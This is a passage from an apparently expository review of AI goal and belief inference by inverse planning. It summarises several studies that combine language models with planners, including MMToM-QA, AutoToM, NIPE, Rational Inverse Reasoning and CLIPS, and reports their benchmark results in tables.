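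The model simulates optimal planning over the next 15 time steps. The simulated drivers planned in the same way, so the test doesn't show how the robot would cope with someone who drives badly. Half of the drivers in the training data turned left, and the network learned that proportion as its prior. An observer that computes likelihoods separately can adjust the prior for a junction where most people turn left, but this network would probably need new training data.

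### Language models as a source of likelihoods

Language models are trained on many descriptions of people pursuing goals, so an observer can use one to estimate how likely someone who wants wine is to open a kitchen cabinet, without supplying a map or a planner. Because the planning is implicit, the observer has no search to inspect or planning budget to set, and cannot easily tell whether the simulated agent is optimal or short-sighted.

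*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on MMToM-QA, a set of 600 questions about videos of people looking for objects in a simulated flat. Half of the questions are about the person's goal and half are about the person's beliefs. The language model estimates the probability of each action given a goal and a set of beliefs, and Bayes' rule combines these estimates over the whole video.

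The researchers found that a large general model was not very good at this, so they corrected it with a smaller one. They fine-tuned the small model on 1,000 simulated videos in which the goals and beliefs were known, then multiplied the large model's probability for each action by

(small model's probability after fine-tuning) / (small model's probability before fine-tuning)

and rescaled the results. If fine-tuning made the small model three times as likely to predict that the person would open the cabinet, the large model's probability for that action triples before rescaling. Nobody has to fine-tune the large model, which in the main test was Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

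| Method | Belief questions | Goal questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 88.5% | 93.0% |
| Large model with the correction | 87.1% | 76.9% | 81.3% |
| Best earlier method | 80.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Large model without the correction | 82.0% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4V, asked directly | 55.3% | 34.7% | 44.0% |

The correction helped much more with goals than with beliefs. A fine-tuned model with only eight billion parameters scored 75.7 per cent by itself, so knowing how people behave in this simulator seems to matter more than size. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points when the researchers moved the questions to five new settings, including a medieval castle and outer space. This is encouraging, but looking for an object in a castle may be much the same planning problem as looking for one in a flat.

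*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) leaves even more to the language model. GPT-4o proposes the possible goals and beliefs, estimates every probability, and suggests which variables to consider. The system starts with a simple model of the latest moment. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds variables or includes earlier moments.

In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts arranging the bouquet. The question is whether she thinks the roses are fresh. The first model leaves out her actions and gives a probability of 0.50 that she does. The system scores a model by taking the negative of its uncertainty and subtracting a small penalty for each variable, so this model scores −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733. That is below the threshold of −0.693, so the system adds her goal and her actions. With the same penalty, an answer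 with a probability of about 0.64 would have been enough to stop. The rule gives confident answers a higher score whether or not the confidence is justified, so a bad likelihood from GPT-4o can make the system stop at the wrong answer. The researchers say such errors occur when several hypotheses are similar.

AutoToM averaged 80.9 per cent across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4 per cent when GPT-4o answered the questions directly. On MMToM-QA, AutoToM scored 75.5 per cent and GPT-4o scored 44.0 per cent. Models specified by hand averaged 82.7 per cent across the five benchmarks, so choosing the variables automatically reduced accuracy only slightly.

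These comparisons are a poor guide to how well current language models can do when asked directly. The newest models that Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues tested this way, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came out in early 2025 and scored 55.6 and 61.5 per cent on a text version of the questions. The comparisons are better evidence that a given model becomes more accurate when it only estimates individual steps and the estimates are combined using Bayes' rule, though a stronger model might gain less from this.

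### Language models in front of a planner

A language model can instead describe the problem and leave the planning to a conventional search. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) does this for an obstacle course similar to Doors, Keys & Gems, with gold, silver and bronze trophies in place of gems. GPT-3.5 translates each sentence of a written description into code that specifies the layout, the rules or what the player did. The system then generates a map that fits the description, uses A* to find the cost of the best plan after each possible action, and applies Boltzmann choice to those costs. The simulated player therefore plans optimally but occasionally takes a worse action.

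The researchers compared each system's answers with people's judgements about 18 scenarios. The correlation was 0.93 for NIPE, 0.66 for GPT-4 when it answered directly, and 0.10 for a chat version of GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was therefore good enough to translate the problem for a planner, even though it was very poor at inferring goals itself.

The direct answers were worst when the rules were unusual. In one set of scenarios, a key opened only doors of a different colour. GPT-4's answers had almost no correlation with people's, and GPT-3.5's had a negative correlation, as if it were matching keys to doors of the same colour. In another scenario, the silver trophy was three steps south of Alice and the bronze was five. Alice walked four steps south. People and NIPE inferred that she wanted the bronze, since she had walked past the silver, but both language models answered silver.

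NIPE has the usual weakness of optimal planners, and would rule out any trophy that Alice could no longer reach.

In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, the language model proposes the goals. A robot watches someone do a task one to three times and has to work out what the task was, such as putting the utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. The language model, which can also interpret images, writes candidate explanations as short Python programs, a planner scores them, and the model uses the scores to revise them. The candidates can be any program the model can write, whereas open-ended SIPS, which also guesses and then checks, guesses words from letter statistics.

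The score depends partly on whether the person did the task efficiently compared with alternatives the planner finds, and partly on how specific the explanation is. Suppose someone puts a mug on a coaster and keeps the mug upright. If few of the easy ways to move the mug would have kept it upright, the person probably meant to keep it upright, and an explanation that includes this requirement gets a higher score.

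The researchers compared the full system with a version in which the same language model refined its own explanations without a planner. The table shows how often the robot completed the task in new scenes.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Simulated, spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Simulated, with counting or conditions | 3 | 24% | 14% |
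| Reconstructed real scenes | 3 | 57% | 10% |

In the real scenes, the full system found the right explanation for three of the four tasks, and the version without planner scores did so for none. Extra demonstrations helped much more when a planner checked the explanations against them.

The planning is bounded by a computing budget and a limit on the number of alternatives considered, but this does not help the system recognise a failed plan. The system rejects any explanation that the demonstration does not satisfy, so if the person drops the mug on the way to the coaster, it rules out the true goal. This is reasonable for a robot that learns from successful demonstrations, but a robot meant to help people when they make mistakes would need a different rule.

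### Interpreting what the agent says

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* describes CLIPS, a robot assistant that infers a person's goal from their actions and their often imprecise instructions. CLIPS assumes that the person plans for both of them and sometimes mentions part of the plan. For each candidate goal, the robot computes a joint plan, picks out the important actions, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to describe some of them in the words they used. The planning is bounded because it uses the same short, repeated searches as the 2024 version of SIPS.

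If someone asks for "the red key" when there are three, the robot can infer which one they mean from where they are heading. If they ask for one red key but will need two, the robot fetches both.

The robot has to leave its own actions out of the evidence. Otherwise it might infer from its inaction so far that the person wanted something that required no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in gem mazes with four possible goals and on 25 problems in a simulated home. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the true goal.

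| Evidence or method | Gem mazes | Simulated home |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, with words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | Not tested |
| People | 0.67 | Not tested |

Guessing would score 0.25 in the mazes, so the actions alone revealed very little. The researchers designed many of the problems so that neither the words nor the actions were enough alone, which exaggerates the benefit of combining them. GPT-4V, whose score is now mainly of historical interest, did hardly better than guessing when given the instruction and a picture of the final scene.

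Planning for two also changes the answer at door B1. Suppose the agent knows that a nearby robot has a spare key. The shortest plan for the blue gem now has five steps, and opening B1 is no longer a mistake: open B1, step through, take the key from the robot, open B2 and step through. With a penalty of 1 per step and β at 1, an agent that wants blue opens B1 with probability 0.84, and one that wants red with probability 0.21. The observer then gives blue a probability of 80 per cent without assuming that the agent is short-sighted. If the agent asks for the key, blue becomes even more likely, because no sensible plan for the red gem requires one.
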